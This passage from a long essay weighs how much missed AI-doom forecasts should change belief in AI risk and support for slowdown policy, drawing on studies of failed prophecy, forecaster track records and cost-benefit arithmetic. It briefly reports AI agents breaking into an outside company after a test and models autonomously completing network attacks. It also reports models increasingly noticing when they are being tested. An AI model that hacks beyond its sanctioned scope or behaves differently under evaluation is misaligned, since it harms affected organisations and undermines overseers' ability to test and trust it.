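The history of failed alarms counts most against very confident forecasts. Some advocates put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, and they have to explain why their confidence is better founded than Morgenthau's or Ehrlich's. This history is a reason to ask for every step of the argument, including how a model that can hack would lead to human extinction, and not to trust the forecaster where steps are missing.

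The record of false alarms counts much less against estimates such as Carlsmith's original 5% or Hubinger's 10%, because a dozen or so false alarms are too few to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% one. The past may also understate the risk. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 paper, notes that killing everyone would be very hard because people live in so many environments, but also that further advances will probably make more devastating weapons possible. Landau-Taylor agrees that technology's power to destroy has grown over time. The rule of three assumes a constant risk, so if the danger is growing, past years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence that future risk is low.

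The history of earlier alarms has almost no bearing on evidence that people can check directly. AISI's finding that a model can take over a simulated network would be true even if everyone who predicted disaster from earlier technologies had been dishonest.

Mueller jokes that if everyone is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10% chance of extinction will boast that they were "90 percent right". He is right that they will have risked very little. But he gives no probability of his own, and the failed prophecies he has collected can't show whether the true probability is 5% or 0.1%.

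## Doubling down or standing firm

When a predicted event doesn't happen on time, forecasters usually keep most of their beliefs. Critics of the slowdown advocates call this doubling down, but people behave in much the same way when they are right to stand firm because the miss had little to do with their reasons. Telling the two apart requires comparing what a person said before the miss with how they responded to it. Most of the leading advocates do fairly well by that comparison, but a few don't, and neither does the best-known sceptic of the AI boom.

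### The flying-saucer study

The idea that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and some paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. When neither arrived, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, members who had shunned recruits then began seeking newspaper coverage and converts. Festinger explained this as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which the followers could ease by persuading others that they had been right.

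Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, argues from the researchers' recently unsealed notes that this account is largely false and that the researchers knew it. Martin's circle had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. One follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers, and local parents and police had objected to Martin's efforts to convert teenagers. After the flood failed to come, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved.

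The notes also show that Riecken had let the group treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Riecken pretended to be losing faith and asked for help, so Laughead, who had followed him out, gave a speech that seems to fit Festinger's theory: "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Martin wrote her new message only after Riecken came back and declared that his doubts were gone.

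Kelly makes a strong case about this one group. He also lists later studies of groups that had predicted an apocalypse, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, and none of them found the burst of recruiting that Festinger had led people to expect. It is harder to say whether believers usually give up. Two influential reviews concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly answers that researchers notice the survivors more easily than the groups that vanish. One reader in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspected Kelly of overstating his case, but admitted reading neither the book nor the notes. The same reader pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then promoted it with great success, which would make the psychologists a better example of doubling down than the cult.

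So critics who compare AI safety to a doomsday cult can't assume that its members must have become more fervent after each miss.

### Excuses that are sometimes true

Experts with no religious prophecy to defend also have ways of surviving a miss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and went back to those who had been wrong. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he lists the defences they offered, among them these:

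- **Off on timing.** The event hasn't happened yet, but it will. An expert who had predicted the break-up of Canada could always say this.
- **The near miss.** It almost happened. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed to the attempted coup of August 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded.
- **The right mistake.** The forecast was wrong, but it was the safer error. Some who had exaggerated Soviet strength said that underestimating it would have been worse.

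Slowdown advocates have used arguments similar to all three. When they say "A wrong date is not a wrong argument", they are claiming to have been off on timing. They can cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a near miss, and OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as the right mistake to make.

Each defence can be true. Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so someone who had predicted that Canada would split had come close. Tetlock objected that experts used the defences selectively, explaining how their failed forecasts were nearly right but seldom how their correct ones were nearly wrong. He had also asked some experts in advance how far a given result would change their views. Those who turned out wrong changed their views much less than they had said they would.

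Paul Ehrlich wrongly forecast mass famine for the 1970s, and his response went further than any of these defences. Luu recalls in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Ehrlich said in 1971 he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He later agreed that he would have lost the bet, but added that England was "having all kinds of problems". He published another book on overpopulation in 1990, and in 2015 he said that his language "would be even more apocalyptic today". He became more confident while the world's food supply was growing faster than its population.

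The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos judged such manoeuvres by whether they led to something new. He thought scientists were right not to drop a good theory at its first failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet must be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to the spot. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it.

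Lakatos called a line of research progressive if changes to it kept predicting new facts, and degenerating if they only explained away old failures. His standard example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had expected revolution first in the most industrial countries and explained afterwards why it had come elsewhere. But he set no deadline for giving up a degenerating programme, because it can recover, and insisted only that its supporters be honest about its record.

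*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a forum post for effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, gives a modern example of a bad repair. After a disappointing year, a forecaster might say that the models are already very powerful and only "hobbled" by missing tools, and then that companies hobbled them on purpose for safety. Weak performance would then no longer count as evidence that the models are weak. The claim about missing tools could still be a good repair if the forecaster named the missing tool and predicted how much better the models would do with it.

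### Three tests

These ideas, together with the arithmetic of belief set out earlier, suggest three questions to ask of anyone whose forecast has failed.

1. **Did they separate the date from the danger before the miss?** "Off on timing" is convincing from someone who had already said that the danger didn't depend on the date. It is much less so from someone who thought of it afterwards.
2. **Did their confidence move in proportion?** The surer they were of the date, the more they have to take back.
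3. **Do they say what would change their mind?** An observation that they name in advance can count against them later, which protects everyone from repairs made up after the fact.

Someone could fail all three and still be right about AI, but the answers show how much weight to give their judgement. That matters most to readers who can't check the technical arguments.

People can also technically satisfy the first question without deserving credit. A campaigner might say for years that AGI is almost here, mention once that the argument doesn't depend on this, and fall back on that sentence when the date passes. The qualification counts only if the audience could have heard it. The AI 2027 team had published median forecasts later than 2027, but admitted that they hadn't made them prominent. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, similarly complains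 that some AI safety researchers bury a warning of mass death under paragraphs of dry qualifiers.

### What 20 advocates said in December 2025

By the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 had disappointed people, commentators were talking about an AI bubble, and Sacks and Krishnan had announced that the doomers were wrong. Around then, for the MIT Technology Review package that Obsolete introduces, a journalist interviewed 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, including Hinton, Bengio, Toner, Russell and Kokotajlo. Most said that their timelines had lengthened slightly over the previous year. They still thought AGI was possible and extremely dangerous, and they generally still wanted stronger regulation.

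GPT-5 was one weak release in a year when other models improved roughly as forecast, so lengthening a timeline slightly was about the right response. Kokotajlo was not doubling down on dates, since he pushed his published median back by two years during 2025, then brought it forward again in response to later evidence.

It is harder to tell whether the advocates' fear of the technology itself should have fallen too. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, told the interviewer, "Thank God we have more time". If extra time helps people prepare, then by his own reasoning a later arrival should be a little less dangerous. Kokotajlo gave a reason it might not be: "AI policy seems to be getting worse". More time lowers the risk only if people use it. His argument is more than a way of saving his view, because people can check whether policy got worse. The claim had some support at the time, though California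 had just passed the first major American AI safety law.

Kokotajlo also called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". His anger isn't evidence either way, but he had some reason for it, because they gave their verdict well before 2027.

Toner said her concern hadn't changed because expected timelines had lengthened only a little after shortening by much more. For a long time, she said, people expected AGI to be many decades away, and most now expect it in anywhere from a few years to 20. Someone whose estimate went from 40 years to 10, and then back to 12, would have good reason to sound almost as worried as before. This is a good answer to critics who look only at the latest revision, but it doesn't defend anyone whose earlier estimate was already too short.

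"Concern unchanged" is still a vague result. It could describe someone whose estimate of the risk had slipped from 20% to 18%, or someone who would never lower it whatever happened. The choice of interviewees also matters, because the journalist spoke to people who were still working on AI safety. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" described how a group can become more extreme after a failed prophecy without anyone in it changing their mind. If five members put the chance of disaster at 10% and five put it at 50%, the average is 30%. If the five doubters leave, the average rises to 50%. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* notes that Yudkowsky relied on Festinger's study, so he has lost his main example, but the arithmetic holds without it.

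At least one person left the AI safety movement. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap describes joining it before ChatGPT, writing a book on the subject and building a YouTube following. He now thinks prominent advocates mistook attention for proof that they were right, and have to keep doubling down because their income and status depend on selling doom. He includes himself, and calls going viral for warning that AI might kill everyone "intoxicating".

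His account is valuable as a confession, but he can only guess at other people's motives, and he is careless about what they have said. He writes that advocates claimed a six-month pause would be long enough to avert disaster, but the Future of Life Institute had denied this within days of its letter. He also complained in 2025 that every sign of dangerous behaviour came from artificial experiments, and that there was no sign of AI becoming more dangerous. By his own standard, the attack on Hugging Face the following year should count as some evidence of danger, because it began in a test but hit a real company.

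Amodei has handled a missed forecast less openly than Kokotajlo did. When his forecast that AI would write 90% of code came due, he narrowed it to Anthropic and some companies it works with. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* compares this to the habits of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose fans credit him with 86% accuracy on a set of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. The comparison is harsh, since AI was writing a large share of Anthropic's code, but narrowing a claim after its date is what the first question is meant to identify. The narrowing also matters more for Amodei than it would for Russell, because the speed of progress is part of Amodei's case for slowing now.

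### How old is "not about imminence"?

Russell and the others say that their case "isn't about imminence", an argument much older than GPT-5. Bostrom wrote in the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014) that his argument did not assume that a breakthrough was near, or that anyone could predict when one would come. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that the warnings of autumn 2026 were nothing new and traces them to that book. For this question, their age counts in the advocates' favour, because critics would be right to suspect an excuse if Russell and the others had begun to make this argument only after GPT-5.

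Russell made the same point in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on it. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the danger will arrive. Carlsmith, as described earlier, said in 2021 that his main arguments didn't need the systems to arrive in any particular period. All three had separated the case for concern from any particular date well before the missed forecasts from 2025 that critics cite.

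That doesn't excuse everyone. Marcus complains of advocates who "screamed that AGI is nigh", citing a post by Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. He concedes that the post may not represent all of them, but says it is typical of what he has heard from many. The institute's 2023 notes relied on AGI arriving sooner than many people expected. Advocates who recruited supporters by predicting that AGI was near can't tell them afterwards that the date never mattered, even if better arguments were in print the whole time.

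Some writers have looked for the weakest claim about dates that would still justify concern. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, that nobody can be sure it is more than a decade away, and that any reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years. It holds that this is enough because the stakes are so high. Five years without superintelligence would lower the odds on such a view by only about 1%, so its supporters could reasonably stand firm. But because the passing of time barely counts against their view, they need to name other evidence that would, such as a reliable method of controlling very capable systems.

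### Deadlines that advocates set for themselves

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 LessWrong post by someone who had belonged to the community since 2011, suggested that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", people should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which an investor places in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a certain level, to avoid holding on out of hope.

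He expected that in 2028 people would admit their timelines had been a little too short, then say that AGI was just around the corner after all. A friend of his compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. His explanation was that some people might be projecting an old private pain onto the world, and that they scare one another because it feels like being heard. He didn't claim to know that this was happening, and he accepted that the danger from AI was real. The theory is hard to test, as he admitted, and a person's childhood has no bearing on whether their argument is sound.

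The proposal is more useful than the theory, but the writer gave two inconsistent conditions for reconsidering. He first asked whether 2028 would feel like 2025. Later he wrote that people should reconsider if they saw "more evidence of increasing direness than of actual manifest doom". In 2026, agents broke into an outside company and OpenAI rated a model Critical for hacking. The world already feels quite different from mid-2025, so the first condition probably won't be met. The second very likely will, because those events are signs of growing danger but not a catastrophe, and advocates and critics could each pick the version that suits them.

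The first person to reply to the post objected that 2028 was too early. They said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that 2028 made no sense on about 80% of registered predictions. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that advocates had given dangerous AI a 20% chance of arriving by January 2028 and critics had given it 2%. If it doesn't arrive, the likelihood ratio is 80/98, or about 0.82. A reader who had been evenly divided between the two views should then give the advocates' view a probability of about 45%, a drop that gives little reason to abandon the cause.

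Now suppose the advocates give AI capable of overpowering humanity a 70% chance of arriving by 2035, and the critics give it 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the likelihood ratio is 30/90, and the same reader's confidence in the advocates' view should fall from 50% to 25%. The ten-year limit set by the writer who searched Twitter for failed predictions, which ends around 2035, is therefore a better deadline than 2028. It also concerns the arrival of such AI rather than a disaster, so good luck or good safeguards alone can't spoil the test. People may still disagree about whether a system could overpower humanity if it never tries, so it would help if advocates agreed beforehand on a sign that such a system had arrived. One example is that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

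The 2028 writer also foresaw that, whatever date is chosen, supporters of AI 2027 could explain a failed forecast by saying that the warning went viral and people changed course. He asked them to say in advance what they would expect to see if that were true, and what they would expect if the forecast were simply wrong. A good answer would name particular decisions. If the forecasters had said how much delay a halted training run or a government limit would cause, and companies or governments then took those steps during 2027, the explanation would deserve some credit.

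Some advocates have since made forecasts that will come due even sooner. Wennerberg quotes a November 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Shlegeris put the chance at "maybe 20%" that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of the collateral damage. He gave a number, a date and an outcome anyone could recognise. If November 2027 is ordinary, someone who had been evenly split between his view and one that allowed no such risk should go down to about 44% on his view. That would be weak evidence against his view, but it would not make the forecast a failed prophecy.

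### Sceptics and their own misses

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster who argues that the AI industry is a bubble, has one of the largest audiences of any sceptic. Luu, a programmer who had earlier found that most famous futurists were poor forecasters, checked Zitron's predictions. In November 2024, for instance, Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. The table shows the three companies' revenue growth over the previous year, from Luu's figures.

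| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 14% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 15% | 17% | 18% |

Zitron also thought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, should have lost his job over the company's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which Zitron considered unrealistic. Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. In December 2024 Zitron said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year before. According to Luu, he had admitted to limited improvement by the middle of 2026.

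A forecaster's confidence matters as much as their errors. Zitron called one of OpenAI's forecasts nearly criminal, which amounts to claiming near certainty, and even one miss at that level of confidence should make a forecaster much less sure. But he seems mainly to have changed how he makes predictions. After one dated forecast, he wrote that "it isn’t super useful to attach things to time", while standing by the forecast itself. Luu found that he then made fewer dated claims and more open-ended ones. Like Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, this may be modesty, but it also makes his predictions harder to prove wrong.

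Luu reports that Zitron's defenders often say he isn't wrong, only early. This is the defense Tetlock calls "off on timing". It could apply to the claim that the bubble will burst, but not to the claim that models had stopped improving, which was about the present, so later events can't make it true.

Zitron has a better defence. In the Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, he says that large language models are not a bad idea on their face, and much of his objection is that they cost five to ten times what they earn. A person can hold that view however clever the models become, just as Russell can fear AGI whenever it arrives. If Zitron had argued only about money, Gemini's popularity and the models' progress would hardly have affected his case. But he also said repeatedly that the models couldn't get better, and he used that to argue that the companies were doomed,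 so his failed forecasts about capability do weaken his financial case.

Luu's audit has weaknesses, most of which Luu admits. ChatGPT drew up the list of predictions, although Luu read the original posts and dropped unfalsifiable claims. Luu also corrected one mistake after publication and expects there are others. The tone is contemptuous, but Luu defends Zitron on one point. Critics had mocked him for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years, when he had said that it would either collapse or raise a great deal more money. OpenAI did raise the money, so the prediction wasn't a miss, though Luu thinks it was too safe to deserve credit.

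Luu also quotes the security expert Michał Zalewski on why people like Zitron become more extreme. A provocative opinion brings attention and eventually becomes a personal brand that its owner can't risk changing. daveshap explains the doomers the same way, and Zitron is one of their loudest opponents. The explanation fits anyone with a large audience, so it doesn't help decide which side is right.

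Pinker is more interesting to compare with Russell, because neither man's main argument depends on a forecast. Pinker says that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He argued much the same in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), before the series of doubts about GPT models that Alexander attributes to him. In November 2026 he was still separating worries about safety from prophecies of doom, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026).

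Pinker can therefore reasonably say that better models don't refute him, just as Russell can say that delays don't refute his view. But the misses do bear on part of Pinker's argument. If abilities were as separate as he suggests, we might have expected each new generation of models to improve at a few things and stall at the rest, but models have improved at many things together. His point about experiments holds up better, since even a very clever system has to wait for results. Alexander's version of the record also comes from an opponent who co-wrote AI 2027.

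Marcus has done more than most people on either side to say what would prove him wrong. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" looks bad given later progress, although much of it was about reliability and truthfulness, which models still struggle with. His 2025 dismissal of AI solving a great mathematical problem as "pure fantasy" looks worse. But at the end of 2024 he had made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, just before the LessWrong writer's deadline of January 2028. The tasks range from mastering a new video game within hours to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and a panel of judges will decide the result. The bet is about AI's capabilities, not its dangers, and Marcus wants more work on safety whatever the outcome.

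## What a missed forecast changes about slowdown policy

Lowering an estimate of the risk after a missed forecast doesn't settle whether to support a slowdown. Even a small chance of an enormous loss can justify a precaution with serious drawbacks, while a slowdown that would achieve nothing is a bad idea however large the risk. A missed forecast is often a better reason to change the kind of slowdown than to give up on slowing down.

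### A rule for deciding

The simplest method is to compare the loss that a slowdown should prevent with what it would cost:

*Slow down if p × r × L > C*

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the slowdown, *r* is the share of that chance the slowdown would remove, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the delay.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would cost $10,000 trillion (*L*) and a slowdown would cost $10 trillion (*C*). Those are very roughly 90 years and one month of the world's current output. If the slowdown would remove 5% of the risk, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2%, because 2% × 5% × $10,000 trillion is $10 trillion. If it would remove only 1%, *p* has to be above 10%.

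The reader in the earlier example cut their estimate from 12.8% to 8.5% when a forecaster's date passed. The effect on their decision depends on *r*:

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even *p* | Expected benefit at 12.8% | Expected benefit at 8.5% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | $64 trillion | $42.5 trillion | $10 trillion |
| 1% | 10% | $12.8 trillion | $8.5 trillion | $10 trillion |

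At 5% the reader should support the slowdown both before and after the miss, but at 1% the miss reverses the decision. Lowering *p* by a third changes the answer only if the expected benefit before the miss was less than one and a half times the cost.

Under the same rule and costs, the median worried participant in the 2023 debate, who put the risk at 20%, should support any slowdown that removes more than 0.5% of that risk. The median sceptic, who put it at 0.12%, should oppose any slowdown that removes less than 83% of it. A missed forecast date would not lead them to the same policy.

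The answer also depends on what counts as a loss. Someone who includes everyone who might live in future centuries could multiply *L* by a thousand or more, and would then favour a slowdown at almost any *p*. Almost no forecast could change their mind, which is a good reason to distrust the calculation when the loss is that large.

The hardest number to estimate is *r*, which nobody has measured. In his November essay, Amodei criticises people who treat building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. The value of a slowdown therefore depends entirely on the work people do during it. Reasonable people could easily disagree about *r* by a factor of ten, which would matter far more than the reader's one-third cut to *p*.

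### What the rule leaves out

Money is a poor measure of lost medical progress. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a year's slowdown would postpone this by a year, the slowdown would lead to 6 million more deaths. If it also cut the chance that everyone dies by 1%, from 8.5% to 8.415%, it would save about 7 million lives on average, so the decision would be close even without counting money.

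That comparison probably makes a slowdown look worse than it would be. Researchers could keep using existing models while companies delayed new ones, and clinical trials take years however good the AI is. The expected cures also depend on a forecast about AI. If a prediction of AGI failed because the technology was weaker than expected, both catastrophe and cures are less likely than they seemed, so it would be inconsistent to lower *p* without also lowering *C*.

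Slowing down can increase risk, making *r* negative, if a less careful rival takes the lead. Bove (2026), in *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*, reports Sacks's warning at Davos that the United States risked a "self-inflicted injury". Sacks was complaining about public pessimism and a proliferation of state laws, not a slowdown agreed between countries, but his worry applies to any country that slows alone. Suppose a slowdown would remove 5% of the risk if rivals joined it and add 3% if a less careful rival took the lead instead. If each outcome is equally likely, the average reduction is 1%, which is small enough that a missed forecast could change whether slowing is justified.

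Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that there are other ways to hold China back. He asks Amodei whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. The question is useful because it separates the fear of rivals from objections that would remain even if everyone paused, such as the loss of AI's benefits.

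The rule also leaves out the option to wait and learn more. Suppose the slowdown removes 1% of the risk, which the reader puts at 20% if the forecaster's picture of AI is sound and 2% if it isn't. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal whether the picture is sound, and that the reader would then support a slowdown only if it was. The table gives the expected gain from each choice, after subtracting the cost of the slowdown.

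| | Slow down now | Wait, if a later slowdown would still remove 1% | Wait, if a later slowdown would remove only 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the miss | +$2.8 trillion | +$6 trillion | +$2.4 trillion |
| After the miss | −$1.5 trillion | +$3.6 trillion | +$1.4 trillion |

If waiting did no harm, it would be the better choice even before the miss. If waiting made a slowdown less effective, acting at once would have been slightly better before the miss, and waiting would be better after it. In this case the missed forecast is a reason to watch for another year, but not a reason to dismiss the risk. The example overstates the value of waiting, because a single year is unlikely to settle the question. Resolving even the best crux from the 2023 debate would have narrowed the gap between the two sides only slightly.

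### When AI takes longer than expected

If dangerous AI is further away than an advocate thought, an immediate pause is less urgent and would probably do less good. The reasoning behind Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 implies that a year of delay is most valuable when companies have models that closely resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. So if a forecast moves from 2027 to 2032, the best time for a pause also moves later.

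A pause that comes too early may be hard to repeat. Companies and governments that accepted the losses from one pause and saw nothing happen would be reluctant to accept them again. A country that uses up its lead over a rival during a pause can't use the same lead for a second one. Chipmakers would keep making chips during a pause in training, so companies could train much larger models immediately afterwards and recover some of the lost time.

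Longer timelines leave more time for preparation that lasts. Governments can develop ways to check whether a rival has really stopped training, companies can make their models harder to steal, and researchers can work on alignment, where results accumulate. "Pacing the Frontier" calls for tools of this kind, which would still be useful if its signatories' forecasts about automated research turned out to be several years early. Some people in the field doubt that even a century of research would solve the technical problem. For them, a few extra years make little difference unless they lead to many more.

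### The cost of a false alarm

None of the early calls produced a general pause, so past false alarms and exaggerations have delayed technology very little. They may have done more harm by reducing credibility. Suppose a future warning concerns a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a slowdown would remove 30% of that risk. Using the same invented figure for the loss from a catastrophe, heeding the warning would be worth about $600 trillion. If an earlier false alarm made governments 10 percentage points less likely to listen, the expected loss would be about $60 trillion, six times the cost of an unnecessary slowdown.

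There is some evidence that false alarms do this kind of damage. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas with a higher rate of false warnings. The comparison with AI is loose, because people in those areas hear repeated warnings from one official service, while warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with one another. But the public may not distinguish among them, in which case one campaigner's exaggeration would make people less willing to listen to a more careful person.

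Marcus argues that advocates who announced that AGI was near sped up the AI development they wanted to slow, which he calls an own goal. Drawing on Mock's account, he says the publicity helped AI companies become enormously rich on promises they hadn't kept. He thinks the hype may also partly explain why Hegseth fought so hard to control the technology. He adds that governments then began to use unreliable systems in war, while cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography received too little attention.

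Marcus shows that the advocates and the companies made similar claims, but he doesn't show how much difference the advocates made. The companies did their own advertising, and hundreds of millions of people could try the products. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from customers who find the models useful, whatever Yudkowsky has said about them. Marcus also assumes that the advocates were overselling a weak technology. In summer 2025 he wrote that he could hardly find any field in which language models acted without human help, but a year later AISI's tests showed models completing a 32-step attack by themselves.

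AI's progress weakens the complaint that warnings about it are hype, but may strengthen the complaint that they backfire. If AI really is powerful, telling a defence ministry so is an effective way to make the ministry want more of it. Amodei's strategy has a similar problem. He founded Anthropic to show that a leading company could be careful and to pressure others into copying it, but he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

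Official attention has also had modest benefits. In September 2026 the White House set up an incident hotline with China and agreed with six technology companies on voluntary safety steps. But Hegseth's contract with Altman shows that such attention can also go badly. Advocates who want to avoid hurting their own cause could describe particular dangers and defences, and leave out the claim that whoever builds AGI first will control the future.

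The own-goal argument is about how people campaign for a slowdown. It gives no reason to think that a slowdown would be harmful if governments agreed to one.

### The cost of waiting for certainty

Advocates reply that waiting until the danger is certain means acting too late. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AISI estimates that the length of software task that models can complete is doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would grow about fiftyfold in the two years a law might take to write and enforce.

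Companies also find out late what their models can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says it wasn't obvious in advance when past models would gain their abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities soon, doesn't know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. A government that waits for a clear demonstration of a dangerous ability before acting might first see that ability used in an attack.

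This is a good argument for acting on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't help decide which year to act, because it could have been made in 2023 and could still be made in 2035. An advocate who relies on it alone is recommending a slowdown at all times, and has to explain why this year's evidence is stronger than last year's. Amodei does this by pointing to the faster progress and the break-in of 2026. A government can reduce the harm from acting slowly by passing a law now that takes effect only when a particular danger appears.

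### What should trigger a slowdown

The condition that starts a slowdown determines how much damage a bad forecast can do.

| Trigger | Example | If AI advances more slowly than forecast | If AI advances faster than forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The six-month pause proposed in March 2023 | The slowdown comes too early | It comes too late |
| Computation | A limit on the size of a training run | The limit catches harmless models | Efficient training produces dangerous models below the limit |
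| A capability | OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | The slowdown starts later or never | It starts sooner, if the tests work |

The Future Society's lowest limit shows how easily regulators can set a compute limit too low.

A capability threshold largely removes the problem of dates, and simple algebra shows why. Let *a* be the chance that dangerous AI arrives in the period and *q* the chance of catastrophe if it does, so that *p* = *a* × *q*. An immediate pause costs *C* whether or not the AI arrives, so it is worthwhile if *a* × *q* × *r* × *L* is more than *C*. A slowdown that starts only when the AI is about to arrive has an expected cost of *a* × *C*. The *a* appears on both sides and cancels, leaving:

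*Slow down at the threshold if q × r × L > C*

Suppose *a* is 50%, *q* is 20%, *r* is 1%, and the costs are as before. An immediate pause just breaks even, with a cost and an expected benefit of $10 trillion each. If a missed forecast lowers *a* to 25%, the pause's expected benefit halves and it is no longer worthwhile. A slowdown at the threshold would prevent an expected loss of $20 trillion for a cost of $10 trillion whether *a* is 50% or 25%. Russell's claim that the case "isn't about imminence" is right for a slowdown at the threshold, as long as the miss doesn't change the estimate of how dangerous the AI would be, but wrong for a pause this year.

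The algebra assumes that the tests work and that *r* is as large for a slowdown at the threshold as for an earlier one. A test that misses the danger leaves the risk in place, and a false alarm over a harmless model causes an unnecessary slowdown. Pachocki expects the tests to become less reliable because models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested. Companies must also pay for testing and monitoring even if no model ever reaches the threshold, though that should cost far less than a pause.

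In November 2026 Pachocki proposed another trigger that a company can watch while a model is still in training. It is called perplexity, and it concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The logarithm of perplexity is:

*log-perplexity = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)*

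A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A model that scored 0.76, or about 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Very small improvements in prediction can therefore accompany large gains in ability. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.70 and 0.68.

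In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi quotes a METR researcher, speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a much better measure than computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computation more efficiently. But Zvi points out that perplexity covers only pretraining. Most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training, so the two models have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and a perplexity limit would have missed that progress.

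Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft's AI chief has made the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements, which would help with both problems, but he did not set an initial limit or a date.

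In the more important half of his proposal, described in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), companies would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. The slowdown would then last as long as it took to build the missing safeguard. This is better than the fixed six months proposed in the 2023 letter, because the slowdown would not end too soon if a forecaster underestimated how long the research would take.

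### From the 2023 letter to the limits of late 2026

The first calls for a slowdown came mostly from people outside the AI companies, who wanted everyone to stop at once. In September 2023, Anthropic instead published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Because this promise depended on capabilities and safeguards, it would still apply even if forecasts of AI progress had the dates wrong.

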